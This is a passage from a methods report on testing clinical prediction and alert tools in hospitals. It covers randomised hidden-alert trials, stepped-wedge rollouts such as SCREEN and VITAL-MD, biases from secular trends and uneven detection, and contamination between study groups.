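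How many more admissions a trial needs when it analyses unflagged patients too depends on how common the outcome is among them. Suppose a tool flags a tenth of admissions and lowers their risk of deterioration from 20% to 10%, while the other admissions have a 1% risk that the tool does not change. A trial that analyses only flagged patients needs about 400 of them, or 4,000 admissions, for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. A trial that analyses everyone needs about 7,300 admissions, because the overall risk falls only from 2.9% to 1.9%. Hospitals can avoid choosing between these analyses by randomising all patients, storing every score and planning in advance to analyse the flagged patients separately.

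### Faults in the build

Hiding an alert can be difficult, and two hospital systems have published accounts of what went wrong. *Development to implementation to evaluation* (Morrison, Overley and colleagues, 2026) describes the PRECISE trial at six Emory Healthcare hospitals in Georgia. A machine-learned algorithm sorts patients with suspected infection into four groups by temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure. Earlier analyses suggested that patients in Group D survive more often if they receive balanced fluids, whose salts are closer to those of blood, instead of ordinary saline.

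Whenever a clinician orders saline, the software checks the patient's age and vital signs and whether staff suspect infection. It then calculates how far the patient's measurements are from each group's typical values and assigns the patient to the nearest group. If that is Group D, the software draws a 1 or a 2 and stores the number. Patients with a 1 receive usual care. For patients with a 2, a message suggests balanced fluids each time someone orders saline in the emergency department or intensive care.

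Before launch, the Emory team ran the algorithm in silent mode and recalculated 25 patients' groups outside the record system. Four patients had missing vital signs, and the software had classified them by reading each missing value as zero. The team added a rule to exclude such patients, and the next 25 checks all matched. The team also dropped its first type of alert, which would have fired on saline orders inside standard treatment bundles and might have led doctors to ignore it. The final version still misses fluids that a doctor orders aloud in an emergency.

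Reading missing values as zero would have enrolled the wrong patients in both groups and blurred any benefit, but it would not have favoured either group because the mistake occurs before the random draw. A fault after the draw is more dangerous, since showing "hidden" alerts to staff would erase the difference the trial is meant to measure. The team therefore also created 15 simulated patients and confirmed that the alert fired only for those who should receive it. By the time of the report, the software had randomised 2,012 patients, and the investigators had not yet published outcomes.

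Barnado, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Report in Using a Laboratory-Based Decision Support Alert*, tested a statistical model that predicts autoimmune disease in people with a positive antibody test at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. A background alert, invisible to doctors, randomised each patient whose antibody level was high enough, but the randomisation later stopped. The model scored everyone. The study team read the scores in one group and offered high-risk patients a faster appointment with a specialist, while nobody looked at the scores in the other group.

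In December 2023, part of a laboratory machine broke. An outside laboratory took over the measurement and returned its results as scanned documents. The alert could not read these, so staff had to randomise 305 patients by hand over about eight weeks. A few months later the laboratory moved and the test's name changed, so the alert missed another 82 patients. The team noticed both failures quickly because someone read a report of new enrolments every day. A hospital that plans to keep a holdout running for years will need a similar routine check, since its laboratories and software will change many times.

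### Effects on care and survival

The MetroHealth trial is a good example of testing an alert that has an obvious follow-up action. The alert came from Epic's machine-learned sepsis model, a regression that its developers fitted to data from about 405,000 hospital encounters. MetroHealth first ran the model silently for nine months, then took it live in the emergency department in August 2019. For half the patients who triggered an alert, the software displayed a flag on the department's tracking board and sent a message to a pharmacist. For the other half, it only recorded the alert.

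*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 598 patients. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the flag and 3.0 hours without it. Over 28 days, patients in the flag group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 days in the other group. About 30% of patients in each group never received antibiotics, so the flag is less likely to have changed who entered the timing comparison. Patients had either both the flag and the pharmacist's message or neither, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

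SmartAlert, a machine-learned tool at two Stanford hospitals, predicts when a repeat blood test will show nothing new and advises doctors to skip it. Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues (2025, *SmartAlert*) evaluated it in a randomised pilot covering 9,270 admissions between August 2024 and March 2025. Patients in the intervention group averaged 1.54 blood counts in the 52 hours after an alert, 15% fewer than the 1.82 in the control group.

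Deaths are less common than antibiotic treatment or blood tests, so trials need many more patients to measure an effect on mortality. A sepsis trial in intensive care in Malmö, Sweden, had 305 patients. With that number and a death rate near 20%, chance alone could easily produce a difference in mortality of up to nine percentage points between the groups.

The largest trial tested a machine-learned tool that reads electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and warns doctors about patients at high risk of dying. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, studied 15,965 patients of 39 physicians in Taiwan. Their conference abstract, *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality*, describes a trial that randomised patients rather than physicians. The same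 physician could therefore have patients in both groups, a problem discussed later under contamination.

A related Taiwanese trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested a machine-learned alert for hearts that pump weakly in 13,631 hospital patients whose doctors were not heart specialists. Taj and colleagues criticised this trial for allocating patients by record number. They rated it at high risk of bias overall because the investigators changed the main outcome and updated the trial's registration after they finished collecting data.

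| Trial | Type of tool | Patients | Deaths, alert shown | Deaths, alert withheld | Deaths counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moja and colleagues | Fixed rules | 6,480 | 5.9% | 6.2% | In hospital |
| Wilson and colleagues, two non-teaching hospitals only | Fixed rule | 765 | 15.6% | 8.6% | Within 14 days |
| Tarabichi and colleagues | Machine-learned | 598 | 6.0% | 9.9% | Within 28 days |
| Lin and colleagues | Machine-learned | 15,965 | 3.6% | 4.3% | Within 90 days |
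| Weak-heart alert trial | Machine-learned | 13,631 | 4.3% | 4.5% | Within 30 days |

The difference at MetroHealth looks large, but it is based on 17 deaths against 31 and could be due to chance. In the trial by Lin and colleagues, the difference of 0.7 percentage points amounts to about 56 deaths. If the two groups were of equal size, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.3 points, so the benefit is probably real but could be very small. It occurred mainly among patients whose electrocardiograms the tool classed as high-risk. Their hazard of death was 31% lower. A warning that works would be expected to produce this concentration, since the tool flags only high-risk patients, and the investigators had planned the analysis in advance. Taj and colleagues, however, treat the concentration as a reason for caution.

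The kidney alert did not improve patients' outcomes on average. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the silent group had died, started dialysis or developed worse kidney injury. But results varied between hospitals. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients in the alert group died, compared with 33 of 386 in the silent group. At the four teaching hospitals, deaths were slightly less common with the alert, but the difference could be due to chance.

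Wilson and colleagues could not explain the excess deaths. Alerts led doctors to order intravenous fluids and urine tests somewhat more often, but this did not appear to account for the deaths. The investigators had planned to examine each hospital separately, and they added a formal test for differences between hospitals before the alert went live at any hospital where they later found harm. They thought of grouping hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results, which weakens the finding. Even so, if the alert had the same effect on deaths in teaching and non-teaching hospitals, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand trials. An independent board reviewed safety data four times during the trial, but its analyses combined all six hospitals, so the opposite trends could offset each other.

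Hospitals would probably have missed this without a randomised holdout. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a report of a later kidney alert trial, lists ten non-randomised studies of such alerts, seven of which found that patients did better. The three earlier randomised trials found less benefit and, in some groups, possible harm. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths.

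Whether a tool helps probably depends less on whether it learns from data or follows fixed rules than on whether there is a clear and effective response to its alerts. Sepsis has an urgent treatment that an alert can help start sooner. Kidney injury has no proven remedy, and Wilson and colleagues had warned that an alert might prompt unnecessary or even harmful actions.

### Uneven detection

An alert can change how often staff test for illness, as well as how they record it. Suppose kidney injury worsens in 100 patients in each group. Staff retest 90 of these patients in the group with alerts and 70 in the group without, and every retest detects the worsening. The alert then seems to have caused 20 cases of kidney damage, although the same number of patients got worse in both groups.

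This kind of bias was possible in the kidney trial, because worsening injury counted towards its main outcome and only a creatinine test can reveal it. In the first day, staff tested 87.2% of patients in the alert group and 85.2% in the silent group. If 10% of patients had worsened in each group, that gap in testing would have produced a difference of only 0.2 percentage points in detected worsening. The gap cannot explain the deaths at the non-teaching hospitals, because staff count deaths without any test. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* summarises an earlier kidney alert trial of about 2,400 patients, in which the number of creatinine tests did not change. In the later trial, the alert affected written diagnoses more than testing, with doctors adding kidney injury to the problem list for 70% of patients with the alert and 63% without it.

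Some alerts are meant to find more disease. In the trial of the weak-heart alert, doctors newly diagnosed the condition in 1.5% of patients with the alert and 1.1% of those without it. Random assignment should have put nearly equal numbers of weak hearts in both groups, so the alert helped doctors find cases they would otherwise have missed. They found these cases without ordering more heart scans overall, because they were better at choosing which patients to scan. This improvement in diagnosis does not show that patients lived longer or felt better, and deaths within 30 days were about the same in both groups. The Vanderbilt trial will face a similar limit. Its main outcome is the time until doctors diagnose an autoimmune disease, which an earlier specialist appointment should shorten whether or not it prevents any organ damage.

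SmartAlert has the opposite problem, because its alerts can reduce testing. The number of blood tests is the right measure of whether doctors followed its advice. But if patients in the alert group have fewer blood counts, staff will detect fewer cases of anaemia in that group, and the tool will look safer than it is. Events that staff would notice without a blood count, such as a death or a transfer to intensive care, are better measures of harm. Liang and colleagues report no adverse effect on their safety outcomes.

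Record-keeping can distort results as much as testing does. In THIRST, nurses recorded a median intake of 1,168 mL over 48 hours for patients whose doctors were supposed to limit how much they drank, and 650 mL for patients who could drink freely. The restricted patients probably did not drink more. Nurses made a median of seven entries for them and four for the others, so they probably missed more drinks in the unrestricted group. With only 23 patients, chance may also have contributed.

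Death is the most reliable outcome in this respect, provided that investigators find out about deaths after discharge. Moja and colleagues used a regional death registry to follow patients for 90 days. Wilson and colleagues assumed that patients who went home before day 14 without a recorded event remained free of one. Under this assumption, an alert that kept patients in hospital longer would look more dangerous than it was, because investigators would record more of their deaths. Pletcher and colleagues point out that a larger trial does not remove bias from incomplete follow-up.

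### Randomised testing as a routine

Once a hospital's software can assign patients at random, the hospital can reuse that function for later trials. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, 2021) describes how NYU Langone Health in New York made random assignment a regular way of improving alerts. A/B testing comes from software companies, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and keep the better one. NYU Langone had reason to adopt it because the number of alerts in its record system had grown from 13 to 117 in five years.

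One test concerned an alert reminding nurses to order flu vaccines. Nurses accepted the alert only 2% of the time. Some believed they needed a doctor's signature, so the team wrote a version stating that they did not, and randomly assigned about 4,000 patients to the old or new wording. The alert fired about 23 times per patient per day with either version. The team then found that nurses who dismissed the alert did not realise it would return the next time they filed their notes.

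Removing the dismiss button cut the number to 8.4, and further changes brought it down to 7.3. The team did not randomise these later changes because it no longer doubted that they were improvements. They made the alert less of a nuisance, but there is no sign that more patients received the vaccine. The share of patients who met the vaccination standard at discharge was 91% during the randomised test and 88% to 89% afterwards.

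Another series of tests, which randomised whole practices, compared alerts that urged doctors to counsel smokers by mentioning the extra revenue, the quality of care or the institution's expectations. Doctors acted on between 18% and 27% of the alerts, and neither the wording nor added pictures made a significant difference. The results were imprecise; for example, compared with the message about expectations, the revenue message could have halved the odds of a response or raised them by two-thirds.

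Neither experiment included patients with no alert, so neither could show whether the alerts were better than no alert. Some doctors counsel smokers without a reminder, and the software would count that as accepting the alert if it was on the screen. The Italian doctors resolved a third of the problems for which they saw no reminder. Comparing two versions can also miss harm that both cause. If the non-teaching hospitals had tested two designs of the kidney alert against each other, about 15% of patients might have died in each group, and the designs would have looked equally safe.

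A test that compares versions of an alert can include one in which the alert is hidden. Suppose 10,000 patients trigger an alert, and the software shows it for 9,000 of them and hides it for 1,000. If staff take the recommended action for 38% of patients when they see the alert and 34% when they do not, the hospital can estimate the four-point difference to within about three points either way, which is precise enough to distinguish a modest effect from none.

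## Stepped-wedge rollouts

Hiding alerts for individual patients suits a tool that does little more than display a message. Other tools come with training for nurses, a response team or regular feedback to managers, and a hospital cannot limit these to half the patients on a ward. It can introduce them to one group of wards at a time, and the rollout is a randomised trial if the hospital randomises the order of the groups. Many hospitals would phase the rollout anyway because they cannot train everyone at once. *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials* reports that phased introduction was the main reason, or an important one, for choosing the design in 20 of the 37 trials it covered.

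### The grid and the standard model

Suppose a hospital introduces an alert on three wards over four periods, with one ward starting after each of the first three periods. The alert has no effect, but mortality falls on every ward over the four periods because the hospital has hired more nurses.

| Invented figures | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 5.0%, no alert | 4.5%, alert | 4.0%, alert | 3.5%, alert |
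| Ward B | 5.0%, no alert | 4.5%, no alert | 4.0%, alert | 3.5%, alert |
| Ward C | 5.0%, no alert | 4.5%, no alert | 4.0%, no alert | 3.5%, alert |

Mortality averages 4.67% in the six cells without the alert and 3.83% in the six cells with it. Pooling the cells this way makes the alert appear to lower mortality by 0.83 percentage points. This false gain comes from the secular trend, because most of the unexposed cells are early and most of the exposed cells are late. If mortality had risen from 3.5% to 5.0% instead, the same calculation would have made the alert falsely appear to raise mortality.

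The false gain disappears when the analyst compares wards within a period. In period 2, mortality is 4.5% on all three wards, although only ward A has the alert. In period 3, it is 4.0% on all three.

Analysts usually make these comparisons with a statistical model. For ward *i* in period *j*, the standard one is

Y(*i*, *j*) = μ + β(*j*) + θ·X(*i*, *j*) + α(*i*)

Y is the expected outcome and μ is the overall level. The period effect β(*j*) is the change that all wards share in period *j*. X is 1 if the ward has the tool in that period and 0 if not, so θ is the tool's effect. The ward effect α(*i*) is ward *i*'s constant difference from the average. In the invented hospital, the period effects are 0, −0.5, −1.0 and −1.5 points, and θ is zero. When the outcome is death, analysts often fit the model to the logarithm of the risk, which makes θ the logarithm of a relative risk.

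The model combines two kinds of comparison, which *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* calls vertical and horizontal. Vertical comparisons set exposed wards against unexposed wards in the same period, and random assignment protects them from systematic bias. Horizontal comparisons set a ward's outcomes after it adopts the tool against its outcomes before, which helps when wards differ. If ward A takes the sickest patients and its mortality is always a percentage point higher, a vertical comparison in period 2 would attribute that point to the alert, but the records from period 1 show that the gap was already there. The secular trend can bias horizontal comparisons, so the model has to estimate the trend and subtract it.

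In the final period of a stepped-wedge rollout, every ward has the tool, so exposed and unexposed wards can't be compared within that period. Its data help only indirectly, by showing how much the wards differ when all of them have the tool. A hospital that keeps collecting data for years after the last ward starts will therefore learn almost nothing more about the tool's effect. To keep measuring that effect, the hospital has to delay the tool in some wards or begin hiding alerts at random.

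A completed rollout is also a poor source of records for retraining, because most of its unexposed patients come from the early periods, and their records may no longer reflect current risks.

### SCREEN: 45 wards during a pandemic

The SCREEN trial tested a sepsis alert at five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. The alert uses a rule-based score called qSOFA rather than machine learning. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. A patient scores one point each for a systolic blood pressure of 100 mmHg or less, a breathing rate of at least 22 breaths a minute, and reduced alertness. Two points within 12 hours trigger the alert. A message asks the nurse to notify a doctor and asks the doctor to record whether the patient seems to have sepsis. The nurse in charge also receives a notification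 on a handheld device.

The investigators randomly divided 45 wards into nine sequences of five. The alert ran in silent mode on every ward for the first two months, then became visible in one more sequence at each step until all wards had it. Staff on wards with visible alerts also received training, and their managers saw fortnightly reports on response times, so the trial measured the combined effect of the alert, training and reports. All five hospitals ran a sepsis awareness campaign at the start, which also reached the waiting wards and may have narrowed the difference between them and the wards with visible alerts.

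The analysis included 60,055 patients, of whom 29,442 were admitted to wards with visible alerts and 30,613 to wards with silent alerts. Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises intensive care trials, reports the results published in *JAMA*. The adjusted ratios below are relative risks for death and for the use of drugs that raise blood pressure, and odds ratios for the other outcomes. A ratio below 1 means the event was less common with visible alerts.

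| Outcome | Visible alert | Silent alert | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.94) |
| Admission to intensive care | 6.0% | 5.1% | 1.03 (0.94 to 1.13) |
| Emergency resuscitation call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
| New dialysis or similar treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
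| *C. difficile* bowel infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |

The visible alert changed what staff did. Among patients who triggered an alert, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, compared with 6.8% when they could not. For a lactate test, which helps show how severe sepsis is, the figures were 14.2% and 10.3%. Over the whole ward stay, 80.8% of flagged patients on exposed wards started a new antibiotic, compared with 72.2% on unexposed wards.

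These comparisons of flagged patients are less reliable than those in a trial that hides alerts for individual patients, because the flagged patients on exposed and unexposed wards may not have been alike. On exposed wards, 14.6% of patients triggered an alert, compared with 17.6% on unexposed wards. The mix of patients had changed, and nurses may also have recorded vital signs differently once a reading could set off an alert.

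The estimated reduction in deaths depends entirely on adjustment. Slightly more patients died with the visible alert (3.18%) than without it (3.14%), but the adjusted risk was 15% lower. Both results can hold only if about 3.7% of the exposed patients would have died had the alert stayed silent. The analysis therefore implies that time and circumstances would have raised mortality by about 0.6 points, and that the alert offset this rise.

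Such a rise is plausible because the pandemic began a few months into the trial. Most unexposed patients were admitted before the pandemic or early in it, and most exposed patients were admitted later. COVID-19 was diagnosed on admission in 11.8% of exposed and 5.2% of unexposed patients. Exposed patients were also more likely to have weakened immune systems (22.7% against 15.8%). If COVID-19 alone explained the 0.6 points, the death rate must have been about nine percentage points higher in patients with the infection than in other patients.

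The pandemic also disrupted the schedule. According to *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2021), the hospitals turned some wards into intensive care units, and the investigators excluded those wards while they were converted. Admissions fell by more than half at the peak, so the investigators lengthened two periods from two months to three. Other wards took only patients with suspected or confirmed COVID-19. Mortality on those wards followed a different trend, which violates the standard model's assumption that all wards share one trend. The investigators expected such wards to be more common in the exposed group and planned to include each ward's COVID-19 status in the model.

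The standard model estimates a separate, fixed effect for every period. The SCREEN plan instead lists random effects for "wards and periods", which makes the adjustment harder to judge. The model treats these effects as draws from a common distribution and pulls them towards its average. If it let period effects vary independently from ward to ward, it would not fully remove a rise in mortality that every ward shared.

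*JAMA* published a letter on the trial, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Hospital Ward Patients* (Brender and Auerbach, 2025). A physician's critique in Sensible Medicine, *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, objects that the published conclusion omits the crude result and the fact that the trial counted only deaths in hospital. A patient who went home on day 10 and died on day 20 therefore counted as a survivor. The critique calls the benefit minuscule and puts the crude reduction at one death per 1,000 patients, but crude mortality was slightly higher with screening. The adjusted estimate is one death prevented for every 206 patients screened.

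The critique also attributes the extra resuscitation calls, dialysis and bowel infections to overtreatment. That may be right, since the alert led to more antibiotic use, which can cause *C. difficile* infection. But these figures come from the same comparison of earlier and later patients as the mortality result. Too little adjustment would make the trial overstate these harms and understate the mortality benefit, and too much would do the reverse. SCREEN provides reasonable evidence that the programme did not raise mortality, but much weaker evidence that it reduced mortality by as much as 15%.

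### VITAL-MD: four hospitals in one year

VITAL-MD, the South Korean trial of the cardiac arrest alert described at the beginning of the report, randomised whole hospitals. Unlike SCREEN, it tests machine learning. Kim and colleagues divided the year from April 2025 to March 2026 into five phases of 2.4 months. No hospital used the alert in the first phase, and one more hospital started using it in each of the next four. Until a hospital started, the software stored its scores in a research module that clinicians could not open. The investigators set each hospital's threshold so that the tool would produce about as many alerts as the existing warning system. Any benefit should therefore come from better alerts rather than more of them.

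All four hospitals have completed the switch, and the investigators expect to submit the first results in 2027. They planned for about 72,700 admissions, about 7,000 of which would trigger an alert, and assumed that cardiac arrests among flagged patients would fall from 6.7% to 4.0%. That effect is optimistically large, and the trial could easily miss a smaller one that would still be worthwhile.

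The number of hospitals is more of a limitation than the number of patients. Four hospitals can start in only 24 different orders. Even if the alert did nothing, there would be a 1 in 24 chance of drawing the order that makes it look most effective. A test based only on the random order therefore can't produce a p-value below about 0.04, however well the alert works. Firmer conclusions will have to rely on the model, especially its assumption that all four hospitals would have followed the same trend without the alert.

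Kim and colleagues chose a full year so that the trial would cover every season, but the seasons were not balanced between the periods with and without the alert. All four hospitals were without the alert from April to mid-June, and all four had it from mid-January to March, when winter infections fill the wards. The planned model adjusts for time, season, staffing, bed occupancy and how ill patients were on admission, and it corrects for the small number of hospitals.

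### PRISM: a risk score in general practice

Stepped-wedge trials can also test tools that staff consult at their own pace. NHS Wales commissioned PRISM, a statistical model that predicts each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the coming year. It uses 37 variables, including past use of health care, diagnoses and local deprivation. Family doctors can view the scores on a website and arrange extra care for high-risk patients, which ought to keep some of them out of hospital.

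Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*, tested the risk prediction tool PRISM in 32 practices in south Wales with 230,099 patients. They split the practices into 11 groups, which started using the tool in random order over about a year. After practices received the tool, emergency admissions and visits to emergency departments and outpatient clinics rose slightly, and the cost of care rose by £76 per patient per year. Death rates did not change.

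The size of the rise depends on the scale used. Snooks and colleagues report 1%, but this is the change in the logarithm of one plus each patient's yearly admission rate. Without this transformation, the adjusted increase was 0.005 admissions per patient per year on a base of 0.16, or about 3%, the figure also given in NIHR Evidence's *Introducing a primary care risk prediction tool did not reduce emergency admissions*. Among the 5% of patients at highest risk, for whom the tool was mainly meant, even the direction of the change is uncertain. Their admissions rose on the transformed scale, which gives less weight to people admitted many times, but fell slightly on the untransformed scale.

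The analysis also relied heavily on horizontal comparisons. It reduced each patient's history to one rate before the practice received PRISM and one rate after. The model could adjust for season and trend, but the investigators would drop those variables if they were not statistically significant. Every patient was older in the second phase than in the first, and older people are admitted more often. The model allowed practices to differ in their usual admission rates but not in how those rates changed over time. With only 11 randomised groups, this probably made the confidence intervals too narrow. PRISM could plausibly have had no effect on admissions, and it is unlikely to have reduced them substantially.

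Two features of the rollout help explain the absence of benefit. Practices barely used the website, logging in 260 times in total, or about eight times each. A national scheme was also paying them to identify and review high-risk patients, but practices in the trial did not have to do so until PRISM was installed, so the trial tested the score and the paid reviews together. Many practices printed lists of patients from PRISM mainly to meet the scheme's requirements. Snooks and colleagues suggest that the combination of score and reviews alerted doctors to unmet needs and made them more willing to send patients to hospital. NIHR Evidence adds that doctors often had few alternatives to admission because community services were limited. Similar tools remain in wide use, but their impact is still poorly understood, according to the protocol for a follow-up study, *Emergency admission Predictive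 RIsk Stratification Models* (Kingston, Snooks and colleagues, 2025).

### Effects that grow after adoption

The standard model represents the tool's effect with a single number, θ. As *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025) points out, this assumes that the effect appears at once and then stays constant. But the effect of a clinical AI tool often changes over time. Nurses may need months to learn which alerts to trust, and managers may use early feedback to improve the response. The effect can also fade as staff tire of alerts.

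Suppose the three invented wards repeat the rollout, this time with no secular trend. The alert has no effect on mortality in a ward's first period of use, but lowers it by 0.5 points in the second and by 1.0 point in the third.

| Invented figures | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A (alert from period 2) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Ward B (alert from period 3) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
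| Ward C (alert from period 4) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The alert has never harmed anyone, and by the end it is preventing deaths on two wards. Yet fitting the standard model to these figures, with a fixed effect for each ward, gives an estimate that the alert *raises* mortality by 0.25 points.

The error arises in the last period, when all three wards have the alert. Because the model allows for only one size of effect, it cannot attribute the gap between ward A's 4.0% and ward C's 5.0% to ward A's longer experience. It instead attributes the gap to generally lower mortality in ward A. Ward A should then have had lower mortality than the others in period 2, when only ward A had the alert. Its mortality was the same as theirs, so the alert appears to have increased mortality.

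Kenny and colleagues proved that the standard estimate is a weighted sum of the effects at each length of exposure, a general result that *Time-varying treatment effect models* summarises. In this small grid, the weights are 1.2 for the first period of use, 0.1 for the second and −0.3 for the third. Because the third weight is negative, a larger benefit in the third period makes the alert's estimated benefit smaller.

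This bias also affects larger trials. *A Framework for Parametric Time-Varying Treatment Effects* (2026) calculates the bias for trials of several interventions at once and finds that it often exceeds 100% of the true effect when uptake is slow or delayed. In several scenarios, the main effect was underestimated by more than its full size, so the estimate had the wrong sign.

Analysts can avoid the problem by estimating a separate effect for each length of exposure and then averaging them. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (2021) recommends allowing the effect to vary unless compelling evidence shows that it is immediate. This makes the estimate less precise, particularly for long exposures, which only the first few wards reach. The published plans for SCREEN and VITAL-MD specify a single effect for their main analyses, although SCREEN's fortnightly feedback was meant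 to improve staff responses over time.

A tool's effect can vary with the calendar as well as with a ward's experience of using it. A sepsis alert might help more during a pandemic, when nurses are stretched, whether a ward adopted it last week or last year. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (Lee, 2024) shows that the standard model performs fairly well under this kind of variation. However, an analyst who allows for variation with experience when the effect really varies with the calendar, or the reverse, can again get an estimate with the wrong sign. Investigators therefore need to decide before the trial which kind of variation they expect, and why.

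### Sites that miss their start date

A stepped-wedge trial depends on sites starting on schedule. *Reported problems and responses during the conduct of stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials* (Taylor, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) examined 84 health care trials, 62 of which reported problems related to the design. In 18 trials, at least one site began early or late, for reasons including staff shortages, slow approvals and strikes. Changes of electronic record system interrupted recruitment or data collection in two trials, and a computer failure temporarily removed the intervention from some sites in another.

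Analysts can classify a ward that starts late by its planned date or its actual date, and either choice can bias the estimate. Suppose an alert immediately lowers mortality by one point on the three invented wards, but ward B starts one period late. If analysts use the planned date, they keep the protection of random order but count an unexposed period as exposed, and the standard model estimates a benefit of 0.6 points instead of 1.0. If they use the actual date, they count that period correctly but lose some of the protection. Ward B may have started late because it was short of nurses, and the shortage may also have raised its mortality. If so, its extra unexposed period would make the alert look better than it is.

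Delays can also remove the comparison altogether. *HELP! Problems in executing a pragmatic, randomized, stepped wedge trial* describes a trial of a programme to prevent delirium in older patients. Approvals took longer than expected and the project had a fixed end date, so the investigators started the programme immediately on two units. On a third, they enrolled no patients before the programme began. None of the three units could contribute a comparison with usual care.

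An alert that already runs silently is easier to start on time, because a technician can make it visible on the scheduled day, but the training and staffing around it are harder to schedule. Investigators can allow for this by leaving data from a transition period out of the main analysis, as VITAL-MD does for seven days at each hospital. That is about the average ward stay there, so it is long enough for most existing patients to leave but probably too short for staff to get used to a new tool.

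### Compared with a parallel cluster trial

In a parallel cluster trial, investigators randomly assign half the wards to use the tool while the other half go without it over the same months. A pandemic, a new guideline or a hard winter then affects both groups at the same time, so the analysis does not have to estimate a secular trend. Hemming and Taljaard (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, prefer this design where feasible. They argue that a stepped-wedge trial creates a confounder that other randomised designs try to avoid, because its unexposed observations always come from earlier dates. *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* goes further, suggesting that stepped-wedge trials are closer to before-and-after studies in which the order of adoption is random.

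The risk falls as the number of sites grows. With many wards at each step, the vertical comparisons are informative on their own and the result depends less on the statistical model. Taylor and colleagues found that half of the trials they reviewed had ten clusters or fewer.

Hemming and Taljaard accept four reasons for using a stepped-wedge design, and consider the case stronger when several apply. Managers may allow randomisation only of the order in which sites receive the tool. Sites may refuse to take part unless they are guaranteed the tool during the trial. There may be too few trainers to start everywhere at once. The design can also have more statistical power, because each site serves partly as its own control.

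SCREEN's planners assumed that 22% of the variation in mortality lay between wards, which is a large share. Under that assumption, a parallel trial of the same 45 wards would have had almost no chance of detecting the effect they hoped for, because the differences between wards would have obscured it. SCREEN gained power by comparing each ward with its own past, but the pandemic made those comparisons hard to interpret.

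The argument that everyone eventually gets the tool is weaker than it sounds. Investigators can offer a tool to the unexposed half of a parallel trial as soon as the trial ends, and by then they will know whether it works. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site adopts the tool before anyone has analysed the results. If SCREEN had found higher mortality, all the wards would already have had the alert. *Five questions to consider* also rejects the idea that the design suits tools whose benefit is hardly in doubt. If the main purpose is to measure an effect and experts already agree on what it is, there is no reason to make any site wait. (Whether a delay is easier to justify than a refusal is a question for the ethics of holdouts.)

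Evaluations of clinical AI tools avoid a common weakness of both designs, which is that staff who know their ward's group when recruiting patients may enrol different kinds of people before and after the switch. SCREEN and VITAL-MD took their data from the records of all eligible admissions, so nobody chose whom to enrol.

A hospital group that can activate an alert everywhere on the same day has little reason to choose a stepped-wedge rollout over a parallel trial. A group that can train only five wards a month has to stagger the start anyway, so it loses nothing by randomizing the order. It can also pause when half the wards are using the tool and compare them with the waiting wards over the same few months before deciding whether to continue.

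## Contamination, and holding out whole clinicians or sites

A hospital group that runs a parallel trial has to decide whether to hold out patients, clinicians, wards or entire sites. The choice depends on how much contamination to expect, which way it would bias the result, and what preventing it would require.

### Routes and directions

| Route | Example | Effect on the measured benefit |
|---|---|---|
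| Learning | A doctor who has seen many kidney alerts starts checking the kidneys of patients whose alerts are hidden | Too small |
| Shared work | A clinician with the tool tells colleagues what it recommends, or takes over one of their patients at a shift change | Too small |
| Diverted attention | Nurses spend more time on patients with visible alerts and less on everyone else | Too large |
| Rerouted orders | A doctor asks a colleague without alerts to place an order that would trigger one | Too large |
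| Substitutes | Clinicians without the tool paste their notes into a public chatbot | Too small, if the aim is to compare the tool with no AI |

Learning and shared work are the best-documented routes of contamination. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* covers 234 articles on trials in mental health, mostly of treatments that people deliver. Typically, about one in eight participants in the comparison group had received the treatment under test. The main causes were clinicians who treated patients in both groups, and conversations among clinicians or participants. Clinicians can easily pick up the habits that a machine-learned score encourages, such as repeating a blood test, even if the score combines too many measurements to memorise.

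Diverted attention has the opposite effect and inflates the measured benefit. In the earlier example of 1,000 flagged patients, suppose nurses are so busy with the 800 visible alerts that the risk for the 200 patients whose alerts are hidden rises from 20% to 22%. The trial then measures a benefit of 12 percentage points instead of 10. Diverted attention can also harm patients who never triggered an alert. If it raises the risk for 9,000 such patients from 1% to 1.2%, 18 more will deteriorate, and a trial that analyses only flagged patients will not count them.

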